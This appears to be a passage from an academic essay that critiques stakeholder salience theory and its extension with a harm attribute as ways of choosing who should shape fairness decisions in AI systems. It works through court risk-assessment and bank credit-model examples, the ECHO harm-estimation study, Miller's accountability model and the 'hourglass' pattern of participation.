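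In their last experiment on stakeholders, Ajmani and colleagues rank people directly. They return to the definition from value-sensitive design and add a premise from critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how institutions sustain racial inequality. They read this theory as obliging researchers to prioritise the perspectives of marginalised people. A man from a racial minority with a previous conviction and the prison owner are both stakeholders, and the premise puts the man with the conviction first. Many readers will welcome that ranking, but it depends on a moral theory that the designer has to adopt and defend, as Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge. The premise doesn't settle disagreements among marginalised people. The man with the conviction may want the tool to produce fewer false alarms, while a neighbour of the same race who has survived a robbery may want it to miss fewer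 dangerous people.

### From what managers do to what they should do

The prison owner's return is an instance of a general objection to choosing participants by salience:

1. The salience model predicts which stakeholders managers will give priority to.
2. Power raises a stakeholder's priority, and people can have power without a good claim.
3. Choosing who shapes a fairness decision requires a judgement about who ought to have priority.
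4. An organisation that makes this choice by ranking people on salience treats a prediction of its own behaviour as a justification for it.
5. People who already have power over the organisation therefore gain more influence over what counts as fair.

The salience model can predict how companies will treat stakeholders but be a bad guide to whom they should consult. *Marginalized Stakeholder Theory* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an example from South Africa, where people with HIV and local activists formed the Treatment Action Campaign and challenged 39 multinational drug companies over the price of patented medicines. Their claim was already legitimate and urgent, since lives depended on the drugs. By Chowdhury's account, the companies did not engage with them or change their prices until they stood to lose substantial profits. The model predicts this well, because dependent stakeholders gained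 power and became definitive. But if the companies had used it to decide whom to consult about prices, they would have given the patients only moderate priority until the patients could threaten their profits.

One campaign cannot show how common this is. Bondy and Charles (2020), in *Mitigating Stakeholder Marginalisation through the Relational Self*, claim more broadly that stakeholder theory has tended to improve engagement for people who already had some power, while organisations go on ignoring the rest. Their claim is consistent with the objection, but it covers stakeholder theory as a whole, so it doesn't show that the three attributes are to blame.

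Defenders of the model can answer that the fourth step describes a misuse, because Mitchell and colleagues declined to say which class managers should favour and left to later work how managers "can and should respond" to each type. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help an organisation that has adopted the seven classes as a selection tool. The 1997 paper also encourages practical use by offering managers a more systematic way to sort their relationships.

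Identification, unlike salience, was meant to be normative, but using it to decide who should get managers' attention makes the problem worse. Any one attribute is enough for identification, so the prison owner would qualify just by having lobbyists.

A better defence is the model's original reason for tracking power, which is that a powerful group can stop a firm from meeting legitimate claims. Mitchell and colleagues present this as merging two traditions in business scholarship, a moral one concerned with social responsibility and an amoral one concerned with how firms respond to pressure. On this view, a court that wants to treat defendants fairly should know that a prison company will lobby against fair treatment. That seems right, but it only justifies watching the company, not giving it a say in the threshold.

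Khurram and colleagues describe an attempt to give the model a standard independent of managers' perceptions. Tashman and Raelin argued in 2013 that salience to the firm also depends on how the stakeholder and other stakeholders see the matter, on what institutions expect, and on "hypernorms", which are moral principles meant to hold in every culture. On this view, managers can misjudge who matters to the firm, which would be impossible if salience were simply whatever they perceived. But hypernorms again require a moral theory, and other stakeholders' perceptions include any prejudices they hold. An organisation would still have to decide what to do when hypernorms and those perceptions conflict.

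### Power

Much work on fairness exists because the people a system judges have so little influence over it. A defendant judged by such a system is an extreme case, because the court can lock him up and his only recourse is to appeal. If power determines who influences the system, he gets almost no say, though its errors harm him more than they harm anyone else in the courtroom.

Power also varies with things that have no bearing on fairness. Khurram and colleagues report research suggesting that a stakeholder's power matters only relative to the firm's power to resist. A consumer group that could force a small local bank to review its refusals might be unable to force a national one to do so, even if the refused applicants had identical complaints. Other researchers in their review attribute power to a party's position in a network, since a party at the centre can grant or withhold access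 to others. A community organisation through which a bank reaches immigrant borrowers has this kind of power, and the bank may come to treat the organisation's opinions as the borrowers' own. Chowdhury warns that third parties interfere with how marginalised people represent themselves, and argues that those people should determine their own representation.

Power still matters in practice because a fairness decision achieves little if someone can ignore it. If defendants and their families chose the tool's threshold and judges distrusted it, the judges could disregard the scores. That is a good reason to involve judges early, but it does not make their view of fairness more correct. The legislator's power is different because voters granted it, but then the election justifies giving the legislator a say, rather than the power itself.

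### Legitimacy

Legitimacy seems the most suitable attribute for choosing who shapes AI fairness decisions, because it is the only one that concerns whether a claim is proper. But the 1997 definition makes legitimacy a matter of perception under shared norms, and the people a system judges may not share the norms of the people who run it.

In the paper's own example of the African National Congress, the model classes the movement's claim to equal political rights under apartheid as illegitimate until it won acceptance abroad, although the claim was no less just before then. A historian studying what managers perceived at the time may need that classification, but it would have badly misled a company asking whom it ought to listen to.

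*Stakeholder Legitimacy* (Phillips, 2003) distinguishes normative from derivative legitimacy. A party has normative legitimacy when the organisation owes it a direct moral obligation. It has derivative legitimacy when it can help or harm the organisation, and managers should take account of it because of what they owe to the normative stakeholders. The distinction works well for the prison owner. If he can lobby, officials may have to deal with him for the defendants' sake, but they need not give his income any weight. The legislator is harder to place, because the power to ban the tool is a power to harm the organisation, which gives an elected lawmaker the same derivative legitimacy as a lobbyist.

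Phillips bases direct obligations on fairness, and in *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, a book from the same year, he ties stakeholder status to what an organisation has voluntarily accepted from a group. Employees and depositors fit this easily. Fairness decisions are also supposed to protect people such as defendants and those whom a bank passes over in prescreening, but they have contributed nothing to the court or the bank. Any duty to them therefore needs another basis, such as the ordinary duty not to harm people.

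Neville, Bell and Whitwell proposed in 2011 to narrow legitimacy differently. As Khurram and colleagues explain, they started from Suchman's three types. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the benefits a party offers in exchange, cognitive legitimacy from people accepting a party with little deliberation, and moral legitimacy from a judgement that something is right. Neville and colleagues would keep only the moral type. They argued that pragmatic legitimacy is hard to tell apart from material power, because in both cases the party can grant or withhold something the firm needs. On this account, a large depositor's money gives her power over the bank but does not make her claim more legitimate.

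This removes a confusion, and an organisation using the model for fairness decisions should probably adopt it. But it doesn't settle who makes the moral judgement. If the bank's risk director makes it, a refused applicant's legitimacy still depends on whether he thinks her claim is justified.

Some later versions of the model judge the claim separately from the person who makes it, which helps a little here. Court officials may distrust a man with three convictions and still have to admit that he is right about an error in his record. The prison owner could also have a sound claim, for instance that the tool underrates the risk from violent inmates who then injure his staff. Ajmani and colleagues exclude the owner himself because of his role, which would exclude that warning along with his interest in keeping the prison full.

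Derry (2012), in *Reclaiming Marginalized Stakeholders*, argues for abandoning the question of who and what really counts because it lets a managerial perspective define legitimacy. This criticism applies to the risk director. But if the bank's managers stop deciding whom to hear, someone else has to decide. Derry's argument therefore supports taking the choice away from managers better than it supports not choosing at all. Whoever takes over will need grounds for accepting some participants and not others, whether harm, a legal right or, as some argue, expertise.

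### Urgency

Urgency depends on how the stakeholder sees the claim, so it favours people who know they have one. A defendant may not know that a score influenced his sentence, and people with thin credit files do not know that a bank has passed them over. Mitchell and colleagues expect urgency, when it accompanies legitimacy, to promote "access to decision-making channels", so people who have a legitimate claim but never press it are likely to lack that access as well as urgency.

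The 1997 paper does allow managers or outsiders to perceive urgency that the stakeholder has missed. A public defender who sees hundreds of scores might notice that the tool treats old juvenile offences as recent ones, and object on behalf of clients who don't know about the error. This works only where someone is examining the scores. Khurram and colleagues note that press coverage can make a stakeholder significant overnight by giving its claim urgency, which favours newsworthy complaints over those that are visible only in the data.

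Urgency also depends on timing. Developers usually choose a fairness metric and a threshold before the tool scores anyone. No defendant faces a sentence based on the tool at that point, so the parties with urgent claims are likely to be a vendor with a delivery date and an agency whose budget is about to expire. When a defendant's claim becomes urgent, days before a hearing, the threshold may have been in place for a year.

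Urgency is more useful for deciding which complaints to handle first. Khurram and colleagues cite Eesley and Lenox's argument that only the claim's urgency is relevant, not the stakeholder's. A court can use the urgency of the claims to review Monday's case before Thursday's without deciding who should help set the threshold.

### Several firms and no centre

While Ajmani and colleagues test legitimacy alone, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, set legitimacy aside and keep power and urgency. They study AI supply chains, the networks of firms that provide one another with models, data and tools. They say they leave out legitimacy because these chains are new and little studied, and lack the legal and social processes through which claims become accepted as legitimate.

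If legitimacy is a general perception under shared norms, this is consistent, because there is nothing to measure where the norms have not formed. But the gap in norms is uneven. A refused loan applicant in the United States has legal rights against the lender, while it is far less clear what she can demand from the company that trained the model the lender rents. People can still argue about what that company owes her without settled norms, so legitimacy in Phillips's moral sense would still be usable.

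Using only power and urgency makes more sense given that Hopkins and colleagues want to explain how someone harmed by an AI system gets a response. They distinguish recourse, which stops the harm, from repair, which corrects it, reparation, which compensates for it, and prevention, which reduces it in advance. Power and urgency are plausible predictors of who obtains any of these. But an organisation that used only those two attributes to choose participants for a fairness decision would leave out legitimacy, the only attribute that concerns whether a claim is proper.

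Supply chains also undermine an assumption behind all three attributes. The 1997 model puts a firm's managers at the centre because it assumes that only they deal with every other party and control the firm's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues knew that relations among stakeholders are often multilateral, but they made no claims about networks without a centre. Hopkins and colleagues describe such a network, with six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms, and the users and consumers themselves.

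Suppose the bank buys payment histories from a data company, rents a model from an AI developer, and pays a third firm to adapt it to lending. The data company decides which payments to record, the developer chooses what the original model learns from, the third firm selects the features, and the bank sets the cut-off. Each firm has its own managers, so the same refused applicant can belong to a different stakeholder class at each. At the bank, she may be a dependent stakeholder with an urgent and legitimate complaint. The data company has no record of her rent payments and nobody there has heard of her, so there she is a nonstakeholder. Only the bank might listen to her, and it controls the cut-off but not the data that lowered her score.

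The bank can also be in a weak position with its model supplier. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another, and that a few well-resourced companies dominate the most advanced models. A small bank may therefore depend on its supplier much as its applicants depend on the bank, and it may be unable to deliver a fairer model if it promises them one. Large corporate customers can have notable influence over suppliers, so a national bank could pass the complaint along with some hope of a result.

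The applicant may not know where to complain. Firms increasingly feed one system's output into another, sometimes in loops, which makes errors hard to trace. Hopkins and colleagues list dispersed responsibility among the harms that supply chains have introduced. The applicant's claim can be as urgent as anyone's, but she cannot press it against a firm she cannot identify. Where a single company owns the infrastructure, the model and the product, the responsible firm is easier to identify and the 1997 framework fits better, but that company is also more powerful.

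The legislator and the defendant are hard cases in this analysis too. Hopkins and colleagues place regulators outside the chain, arguing that they may intervene in it but have so far done little to shape it, and a legislator would presumably be outside too. The defendant is inside only as one of the "users and consumers", a group that includes both people who engage with AI passively and large companies that buy it. Yet Hopkins and colleagues hold that a stakeholder should have something at risk, and a defendant who could go to prison because of a wrong score has more at risk than any buyer.

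## Harm as a fourth attribute

In a 2022 article on stakeholder roles in AI projects, the project management researcher Gloria Miller added harm as a fourth attribute alongside power, legitimacy and urgency. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) use her four attributes in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* to identify who should take part in AI projects in India. They describe her harm attribute as the degree to which a project can damage a stakeholder's interests.

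Adding harm as a fourth attribute could help someone like the defendant in the court example, who may lack all three original attributes even though a wrong score can send him to prison.

### People who take no part in the project

Miller (2022) writes in *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects* that most research on project stakeholders treats them as beneficiaries and ignores what the project does to them. She thinks this neglect matters more for AI than for other technology. An ordinary IT project usually affects one organisation or region, while an AI system in a phone or platform can affect people worldwide. The data often come from the public, and the contract workers who label disturbing material may suffer psychologically. She considers the most significant difference to be that AI systems can cause harm, from minor to lethal, whether or not anyone intends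 it.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, draw on Miller's work to separate active from passive stakeholders. Active stakeholders specify, build, deploy or operate a system. Passive stakeholders do none of this, but the system may affect them substantially. They include vulnerable groups, local communities and the people the system makes decisions about. At the bank, the data scientists and the risk director are active, while refused applicants and people with thin credit files are passive.

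Timing adds to the problem because a project is a temporary organisation, and Miller notes that many of its effects appear only months or years after it ends. Suppose the bank's project team finishes the credit model in June and disbands. The first wrongful refusals come in July, and a borrower who took on too large a loan defaults two years later. Neither the refused applicants nor the borrower could have pressed a claim while the team was at work, but the team could have estimated the harm to both.

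Miller divides harm into three kinds. The bank examples are added here for illustration.

| Kind | Examples in Miller's scheme | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Bodily harm, loss of life, limits on rights such as free movement, surveillance, psychological harm | An applicant's distress after repeated refusals |
| Losses | Loss of privacy, security, freedom, money or a job | A creditworthy applicant pays more for a loan elsewhere |
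| Damage | Damage to trust, reputation or the environment | The press exposes unequal lending and the bank's reputation suffers |

The division is a useful checklist, since a team that thinks only about money might forget surveillance. It doesn't rank the three kinds, and they overlap. For example, a wrongly imprisoned defendant has suffered both a limit on his rights, which is a harm, and a loss of freedom. The list is also very broad. It includes both a company's lost reputation and a person's lost liberty, so almost anyone connected with a project could claim to be at risk of something on it.

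### One new class out of fifteen

Adding harm as a fourth yes/no attribute doubles the model's eight combinations to 16, and 15 of them are classes because they contain at least one attribute. Fourteen of these are the original seven classes, each split by whether the project can harm the party. The remaining class contains people whom the project can harm but who have none of the original three attributes, and they are the only people in the 15 classes who were entirely excluded from the 1997 model.

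Harm can also raise the priority of people the model already included. Jauhar and colleagues treat any party with two or more attributes as "an important and salient stakeholder", and the table applies that rule.

| Class in the 1997 model | Attributes without harm | Attributes with harm | Effect of harm under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstakeholder | 0 | 1 | Becomes a stakeholder but still fails |
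| Dormant, discretionary or demanding | 1 | 2 | Now passes |
| Dominant, dependent or dangerous | 2 | 3 | Passed already |
| Definitive | 3 | 4 | Passed already |

Harm therefore promotes three classes. The one group that only harm can identify still fails, however badly the system might hurt its members.

Jauhar and colleagues attribute the rule to Mitchell, but their footnote for it cites Miller's article. The 1997 paper has no such cut-off, since one attribute is enough to make someone a stakeholder. The rule resembles the paper's prediction that managers engage more with a party once it has two attributes. But a rule for deciding whom to invite needs a separate justification, which neither the 1997 paper nor Jauhar and colleagues give.

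One of the paper's own examples breaks the rule that a stakeholder must have two attributes. The example is a tool that would help general pathologists in India diagnose cancer, because the country has too few oncologists. The paper includes doctors and data scientists for their power and legitimacy, and patients because a wrong result could threaten their lives. Harm is the only attribute it mentions for patients, so applying the rule strictly would exclude them. Patients clearly should be included, which counts against the rule.

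Their other main example is a tool that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit crimes. These people qualify on two attributes, since the tool can harm them directly and their claim is urgent. But Jauhar and colleagues propose to involve civil society groups that can represent them, so the people who could be harmed would not take part in the decision themselves. This raises the same problem as borrowed power.

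Jauhar and colleagues concede that their classifications are subjective but think this is unlikely to matter as long as the right parties are included. Under a rule of two it does matter, because a single disputed attribute can decide whether someone is included.

### The bank's parties with three attributes and with four

Suppose the bank is about to choose its metric and threshold. Nobody faces a deadline, and the consumer group has not sued. The managers accept that the consumer group and applicants who were wrongly refused have legitimate complaints, but they have not considered people with thin credit files.

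The last two columns of the table count attributes after adding harm. The narrow reading counts only harm that the model does to the people it scores. The wide reading counts anything on Miller's list, including the shareholders' money and the jobs of the risk director and data scientists.

| Party | Attributes without harm | Class in the 1997 model | Total with narrow harm | Total with wide harm |
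|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk director | Power, legitimacy | Dominant | 2 | 3 |
| Data scientists | Power, legitimacy | Dominant | 2 | 3 |
| Shareholders | Power, legitimacy | Dominant | 2 | 3 |
| Regulator | Power, legitimacy | Dominant | 2 | 2 |
| Consumer group | Power, legitimacy | Dominant | 2 | 2 |
| Refused applicants | Legitimacy | Discretionary | 2 | 2 |
| People with thin credit files | None | Nonstakeholder | 1 | 1 |

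On the narrow reading of harm, which excludes shareholders' losses, refused applicants have as many attributes as the shareholders. On the wide reading, the shareholders gain the attribute too and still have one more than the applicants, as in the 1997 model. Adding harm therefore helps affected people only if the bank first decides to count their losses and not its owners', which may well be the right decision for a choice about fairness.

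Even on the narrow reading, applicants only tie with shareholders, at two attributes each. Counting attributes doesn't rank legitimacy and harm above power and legitimacy, so a bank with one free seat could still give it to a shareholder. An applicant with a deadline would also have urgency, and would come first with three attributes. People with thin credit files have one attribute on either reading. They would pass the rule of two only if something else changed, for instance if a newspaper investigated prescreening and managers came to see these people's claim as legitimate.

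Asking about harm also identifies a party missing from the table. When the bank equalises approvals at 45 in each group, 15 borrowers in group B take on loans they cannot repay, and some of them may end up worse off than anyone the bank refused. People seldom object to getting a loan, so a bank that relies on complaints will hear from the applicants it refused but not from these borrowers.

### Whether the three attributes already cover harm

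Harm may add little to the 1997 model, in which having something at risk already counts towards urgency. An applicant who will lose her house on Friday already has urgency partly because of what she could lose, so adding harm would count the same loss twice.

Harm overlaps only partly with urgency, though, because it also covers people who have no urgent claim. For example, someone the bank passes over in prescreening may lose a chance at cheaper credit without having a deadline or knowing about the loss.

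Whether harm duplicates legitimacy depends on what legitimacy means. If a party is legitimate because the organisation has a moral obligation to it, as Phillips holds, the ordinary duty not to harm people can be that obligation. An applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses then has both legitimacy and harm because of the same wrong, and so passes the rule of two.

If legitimacy is a matter of perception, as in the 1997 paper, a person can more easily be harmed without being seen as having a legitimate claim. Court officials may see nothing improper in a score that ruins a defendant's life. Jauhar and colleagues separate legitimacy from harm still further by defining legitimacy as influence that even the people subject to it would consider justified. In their court example, judicial officers have legitimacy because their decision is meant to be final, and experts in prediction have it because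 they can judge the tool's output. Legitimacy in this sense is closer to authority or expertise than to having a fair complaint. A defendant has neither authority nor expertise, so the model must include harm as an attribute to account for what he stands to lose.

People can also be harmed without having a proper claim. Suppose a more accurate court tool sends fewer people to prison. The owner of the for-profit prison loses income, and financial loss is on Miller's list. He can also lobby, so he passes the rule of two by having both power and harm. A fraudster whom the bank's model catches loses money as well. Counting only wrongful losses would require a judgement about legitimacy. An organisation that adds harm as an equal fourth attribute therefore still needs legitimacy, and it may promote people it had good reason to exclude.

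There is still a case for asking about harm separately. Harrison and Wicks, in *Harmful Stakeholder Strategies*, argue that stakeholder theory concentrates on how ethical relationships create value and has not adequately addressed strategies that stakeholders perceive as harmful. If managers trained in that tradition tend to overlook harm, a separate question would make them look for it, even where a careful judgement of legitimacy would have found it anyway. (Harrison and Wicks are concerned with perceived harm, so their argument does less for people who don't know that a system affects them.)

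An organisation can get this benefit without giving anyone an extra point. It can first list the people whom the system might harm, and only then judge their claims. Miller recommends a similar process for planning an AI project. The sponsor and manager set the goal, then identify everyone whom the system could harm or benefit, even years after the project ends. Next they work out what the project must deliver to prevent the harm or secure the benefit, determine who could hold them accountable if it fails, and assign responsibility for each task. By considering harm in this way, an organisation can find people whom the other attributes miss, and the prison owner gains nothing because his claim must still be justified.

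### Severity, probability and numbers

Miller's scheme defines harm as a matter of degree, but counting attributes records only whether it is present. A slightly higher interest rate and a prison sentence then count equally. To compare harms better, an organisation has to consider how severe and how likely each one is and how many people it could affect. The group that ranks highest on one of these measures can rank lower on another.

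Suppose again that the bank approves 45 people in each group, wrongly refusing 15 in A and lending to 15 in B who will default. Suppose also that its prescreening skips 4,000 people with little credit history, one in ten of whom would have taken a loan and repaid it. In the invented severity figures below, a default is three times as bad for the borrower as a wrongful refusal, and a missed offer is one-twentieth as bad as a wrongful refusal, since the person can still apply.

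| Group | People | Chance of harm | Severity | Total expected harm | Expected harm per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers in B | 45 | 33% | 3 | 45 | 1 |
| Refused applicants in A | 55 | 27% | 1 | 15 | 0.27 |
| People with thin files | 4,000 | 10% | 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 |

A yes/no attribute treats the three groups alike. People with thin files rank above refused applicants by total harm but far below them by harm per person. If prescreening passed over 12,000 people, their total harm would rise to 60 and they would rank first, although each person's small risk would be unchanged. Ranking by total harm favours large groups with minor losses over small groups with grave ones, and ranking by harm per person does the reverse.

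Multiplying probability by severity is also open to dispute, because it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100. Someone with $100,000 in savings and no income may reasonably disagree.

The severity figures matter most. If a default were only as bad as a wrongful refusal, the total for approved borrowers would fall from 45 to 15, the same as the total for refused applicants. But affected people may know better than the bank how bad a default or a refusal is. The bank would then need their judgement to calculate the harm before it could use the calculation to decide which of them to ask. To get around this, it can start with a rough estimate from a broad group and revise it once participants have joined.

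### Estimating harm before a system exists

The ECHO method is one way to roughly estimate harm. While developers can still change a system's design, people imagine what the system might do to different stakeholders if it were biased. Tantalaki and colleagues, who developed ECHO, tried it on AI for diagnosing disease and for hiring.

The researchers first gave GPT-4 a sample list of stakeholders for a loan application and asked it for similar lists for diagnosis and hiring. They kept four of its suggestions for each use. For hiring, these were the applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. They then used five kinds of bias, including representation bias, which arises when the data leave out part of the population, and deployment bias, which arises when an organisation uses a model in a setting it was not designed for. GPT-4 wrote short scenarios for each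 kind, and the researchers refined them. Two uses, five biases and four stakeholders per use gave 40 scenarios.

The judges were ChatGPT-4 and 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying computer science or related subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and, for each one, chose up to two harms from a list that included lost opportunities, extra work, loss of control and damage to health and well-being. Tantalaki and colleagues put the results in a grid with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each bias. Each cell lists the harms that at least half the judges chose or, if there were none, the most popular ones.

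The answers were mostly sensible. For patients, damage to health and well-being was the top choice, or tied for it, under every kind of bias, peaking at 80% for bias from the model's design. For job applicants, 72% chose lost opportunity when developers had tested the system on unrepresentative data. Some answers would also help a design team notice harms it might miss if it worried only about wrong diagnoses. When a diagnostic system relied on poor stand-ins for what it was meant to measure, 79% of judges expected it to stereotype groups of patients and 63% expected it to deny people the chance to define their own identity.

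The grid is much less useful for deciding who should take part. The students found harms for developers and companies too, so this is again the wide reading of harm, under which nearly everyone qualifies. For example, 68% thought that a hiring company would lose opportunities if its data were unrepresentative, presumably because it would miss good candidates. For an applicant, 58% chose the same harm. This doesn't mean the company would be worse off, because the percentages measure how many students chose a harm, not how serious or likely it is. Tantalaki and colleagues leave severity and likelihood to later discussion among experts and stakeholders.

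Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of students as judges is another weakness. Students can draw on their own experience as patients or job applicants, but few have run a hospital or spent years being turned down for work. Some chose violence for scenarios that contained none. The sample is also small, at about 16 responses per scenario. The researchers tested whether the pattern of harms differed between biases for each of the eight stakeholders, and found strong evidence of a difference for only one, groups of patients. Results for four more passed a lenient threshold chosen for exploration. The researchers did not correct for running many tests, so some of the finer distinctions in the grid may be due to chance.

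A more basic limit is that ECHO begins with a list of stakeholders. If the bank's list included applicants but not people whom prescreening had passed over, none of the 251 students would have considered the people left out. The method can help an organisation understand how a system might harm groups it has already identified. The organisation would have to look beyond the list to find other groups, for example by tracing everyone whose data the system uses.

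### Who answers for the harm

Miller also asks who must answer for harm. She starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a bank and its regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Miller reviewed 67 articles and used them to link 16 actors to 22 stakeholder forums through 78 success factors. A success factor is something a project must do or deliver to avoid harm or secure a benefit. The factors cover areas such as training data quality, privacy and decision quality. The links also vary in force. Obligations under the law or within a hierarchy are the strongest, and contractual ones are weaker. The weakest have no formal basis, so the forum has little power to enforce them.

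In the model, the organisation that operates the system has most of the responsibility for effects on society. Operators account for 67% of the links in that category and project sponsors for the other 33%, while the project team and the project manager have none. These are shares of the links that Miller drew from the literature, so they do not measure how much harm each party causes. The people a system makes decisions about are included as a forum, but only the operator and the sponsor answer to them, and never through the strongest kind of obligation. The project team answers to its manager, its sponsor and its own members.

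If poor training data lowered a refused applicant's score, she would therefore have to start by complaining to the bank about the decision. The bank could then hold the project's sponsor to its contract, and the sponsor could question the team that chose the data. But once the project ends, the team may have disbanded and its obligations may have lapsed. Miller considers the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's proposal to license AI developers as many countries license doctors, which would keep developers answerable for their work after the project closed.

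The model describes who should answer to whom, and Miller states that it is conceptual and has not been validated on real projects. A single researcher reviewed the literature, and she acknowledges that her perspective may have biased the results. Nobody has yet shown that projects using the model harmed fewer people or gave them better answers.

Miller also surveyed the public in August 2022, with 98 usable responses from the United States and 50 from Germany. Overall, 85% considered it important that algorithms make fair and understandable decisions. Respondents ranked five parties by how accountable each should be for this. The government came first for 26%, the organisation that develops the system for 24%, individual developers and end users for 19% each, and the organisation that operates the system for 11%. The samples are too small to show which of the top two the public holds more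 accountable.

The comparison between the countries is unreliable. Miller writes that Germans held the developing organisation more accountable than Americans did, and that Americans held end users more accountable than Germans did. Her published averages show the opposite. Respondents ranked the most accountable party 1, and the developing organisation's average rank was 2.51 in the United States and 3.24 in Germany, while end users averaged 3.47 in the United States and 2.70 in Germany.

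In Miller's model, the operating organisation is the party most accountable to the public, but only about one respondent in nine ranked it first. If applicants share the respondents' view, those the bank wrongly refuses may blame the government or the software company, even though the bank set the cut-off and can change it.

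## Assigning stakeholders to stages of AI development

An organisation that has identified its stakeholders must still decide when to consult each of them. The bank's refused applicants could help choose the goal of its credit model, the fairness metric or the remedy for errors, and the bank may make these choices months apart. Jauhar and colleagues observe that most writing on participation does not address this question. They answer it in two 2024 papers from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank in New Delhi, and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering institute. Together, the papers make the fullest published use of power, legitimacy, urgency and harm to organise participation in AI.

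### The decision sieve

The first paper proposes a "decision sieve", a procedure that developers repeat for every decision that needs outside input. Its steps are shown here for the bank's choice of how large a gap in approval rates to accept:

1. The developers identify stakeholders by the four attributes.
2. They choose which of these to hear on this decision, say the data scientists, the regulator and some refused applicants.
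3. They translate the relevant information for each group. The applicants might learn that narrowing the gap from 30 points to ten means refusing ten more creditworthy people in group A and making ten more loans in group B that end in default.
4. They collect each group's views.
5. They combine the views by voting or sorting, and pass the result on to the next decision.

Jauhar and colleagues emphasise translation, which means putting information in terms each stakeholder can use. An end user can do little with an F1 score, which summarises a model's accuracy, and a legal team needs an account of the data collection that it can check against the law. They call translation horizontal when it happens within a stage and vertical when it carries a decision to the next stage. Participants receive only the information relevant to them, partly because someone could use inside details to manipulate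 or copy the model.

Developers decide which stakeholders and which steps of a project enter the sieve. *Participatory AI Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's summary of the two papers, has developers plan the whole project first, then pick the steps that need participation and the stakeholders relevant to each. If the bank's data scientists regard the choice of metric as purely technical, they won't put it through the sieve.

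### The hourglass

Jauhar and colleagues divide an AI project into design, development and deployment. They recommend wide participation in design and deployment, and say technical experts should usually handle development. The last column of the table applies these stages to the bank.

| Stage | Main work | Fairness decisions at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Framing the problem, finding and checking data | Whether to build the model, which goal and data to use |
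| Development | Choosing the model, features and metrics | Whom to protect, which fairness metric to use, how large a gap to accept |
| Deployment | Assessing risks, monitoring, gathering feedback | What remedy to offer for errors |

The three choices that Luo and colleagues describe as the usual fairness decisions all fall in the middle stages of development. Refused applicants could therefore help decide whether the bank should have a model and how it should handle complaints, but they would ordinarily have no say in the model's definition of fairness.

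The pattern comes from the political theorist Jon Elster's work on constitutions. In *The Optimal Design of a Constitution-making Process*, Elster (2008) recommended wide public deliberation before a constituent assembly meets, and more deliberation followed by a referendum once it has a proposal. He recommended that the assembly itself be small enough for a real exchange of views, with procedures that limit the influence of passion and self-interest. Jauhar and colleagues keep this pattern for a different reason. Training non-specialists to comment on technical work takes time and money, and they want a method that agencies with few resources can use.

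They warn against pushing the analogy far, and it fails in two ways that matter for fairness. First, AI deployment has no equivalent of the referendum. According to *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015), Elster reasons that an assembly debates differently when it expects the public to vote on the result. The deployment stage in the Indian papers includes audits, monitoring and feedback but no such vote, so the bank's data scientists would have less reason to think about applicants while choosing a metric. Second, the members of the closed group are chosen differently. Elster wants elections that bring diverse preferences and information into the assembly, whereas the bank hires its data scientists for their technical skill.

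The evidence from constitutions does not clearly favour an hourglass either. Eisenstadt and colleagues studied all 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They graded public participation in drafting, debate and ratification, and compared the grades with how democratic each country became afterwards. Only participation in drafting made a statistically significant difference. Democracy improved after 82% of the constitutions with open drafting, compared with 45% of those with wide consultation during debate and ratification but not drafting. The 82% figure is based on only 17 constitutions.

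The finding is evidence for involving stakeholders early and against relying on consultation at the end. Its implications for the middle stages depend on which part of an AI project resembles drafting. If drafting is like framing the problem, the hourglass correctly places broad participation at the start. If it is like writing binding rules, the nearest equivalent is choosing the features, metric and threshold, which is the stage where the hourglass restricts participation. Either way, a country's democracy score is a distant proxy for the fairness of a credit model.

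Many AI projects already roughly follow an hourglass pattern, with less participation in the middle stages, although they haven't adopted it as a rule. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps publicly documented participatory projects, found participation in problem formulation in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57. Only 16 involved participants in model training and nine in model development. However, *Co-Producing AI* (2025) reports that experts usually keep control of problem definition and deployment too. Both findings can be true if people often attend early discussions without deciding anything, since the project counts measure participation rather than influence.

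Affected people also have few tools to use at the start of a project. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) reviewed the tools that help different groups make AI more responsible. It found few for affected communities, and those help only after deployment. One is a browser extension that tells people who may be targeting them with political advertisements. An organisation that adopted the hourglass would therefore have to create much of the support that affected people need in the opening stage.

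### The exception for urgent claims

Jauhar and colleagues allow urgent claims to override the hourglass, which leaves the middle stages of development to experts. Their example is feature engineering, the work of turning raw data into the variables a model uses, because many biases enter there. If non-experts have crucial information about how developers are doing this work, that information takes precedence over the rule.

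Suppose the bank's data scientists combine the number of employers and the number of addresses in the past five years into a single "stability" score. A farm worker who moves with the harvest would score badly even if she had never missed a payment, and she could easily explain why. The exception would let her take part, but only if she knew about the score, and under the hourglass she has no part in the stage when the data scientists create it. Jauhar and colleagues want developers to resolve such claims as soon as they become aware of them, which works only if someone outside the team can see what the team is doing. The bank could make the exception usable by publishing a plain list of its proposed features before it trains the model.

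The exception also changes the meaning of urgency, which in the 1997 model depends on what delay means to the stakeholder. Jauhar and colleagues justify the priority of urgent claims by the risk to the project, since information that could change its direction may arrive too late for the developers to correct course.

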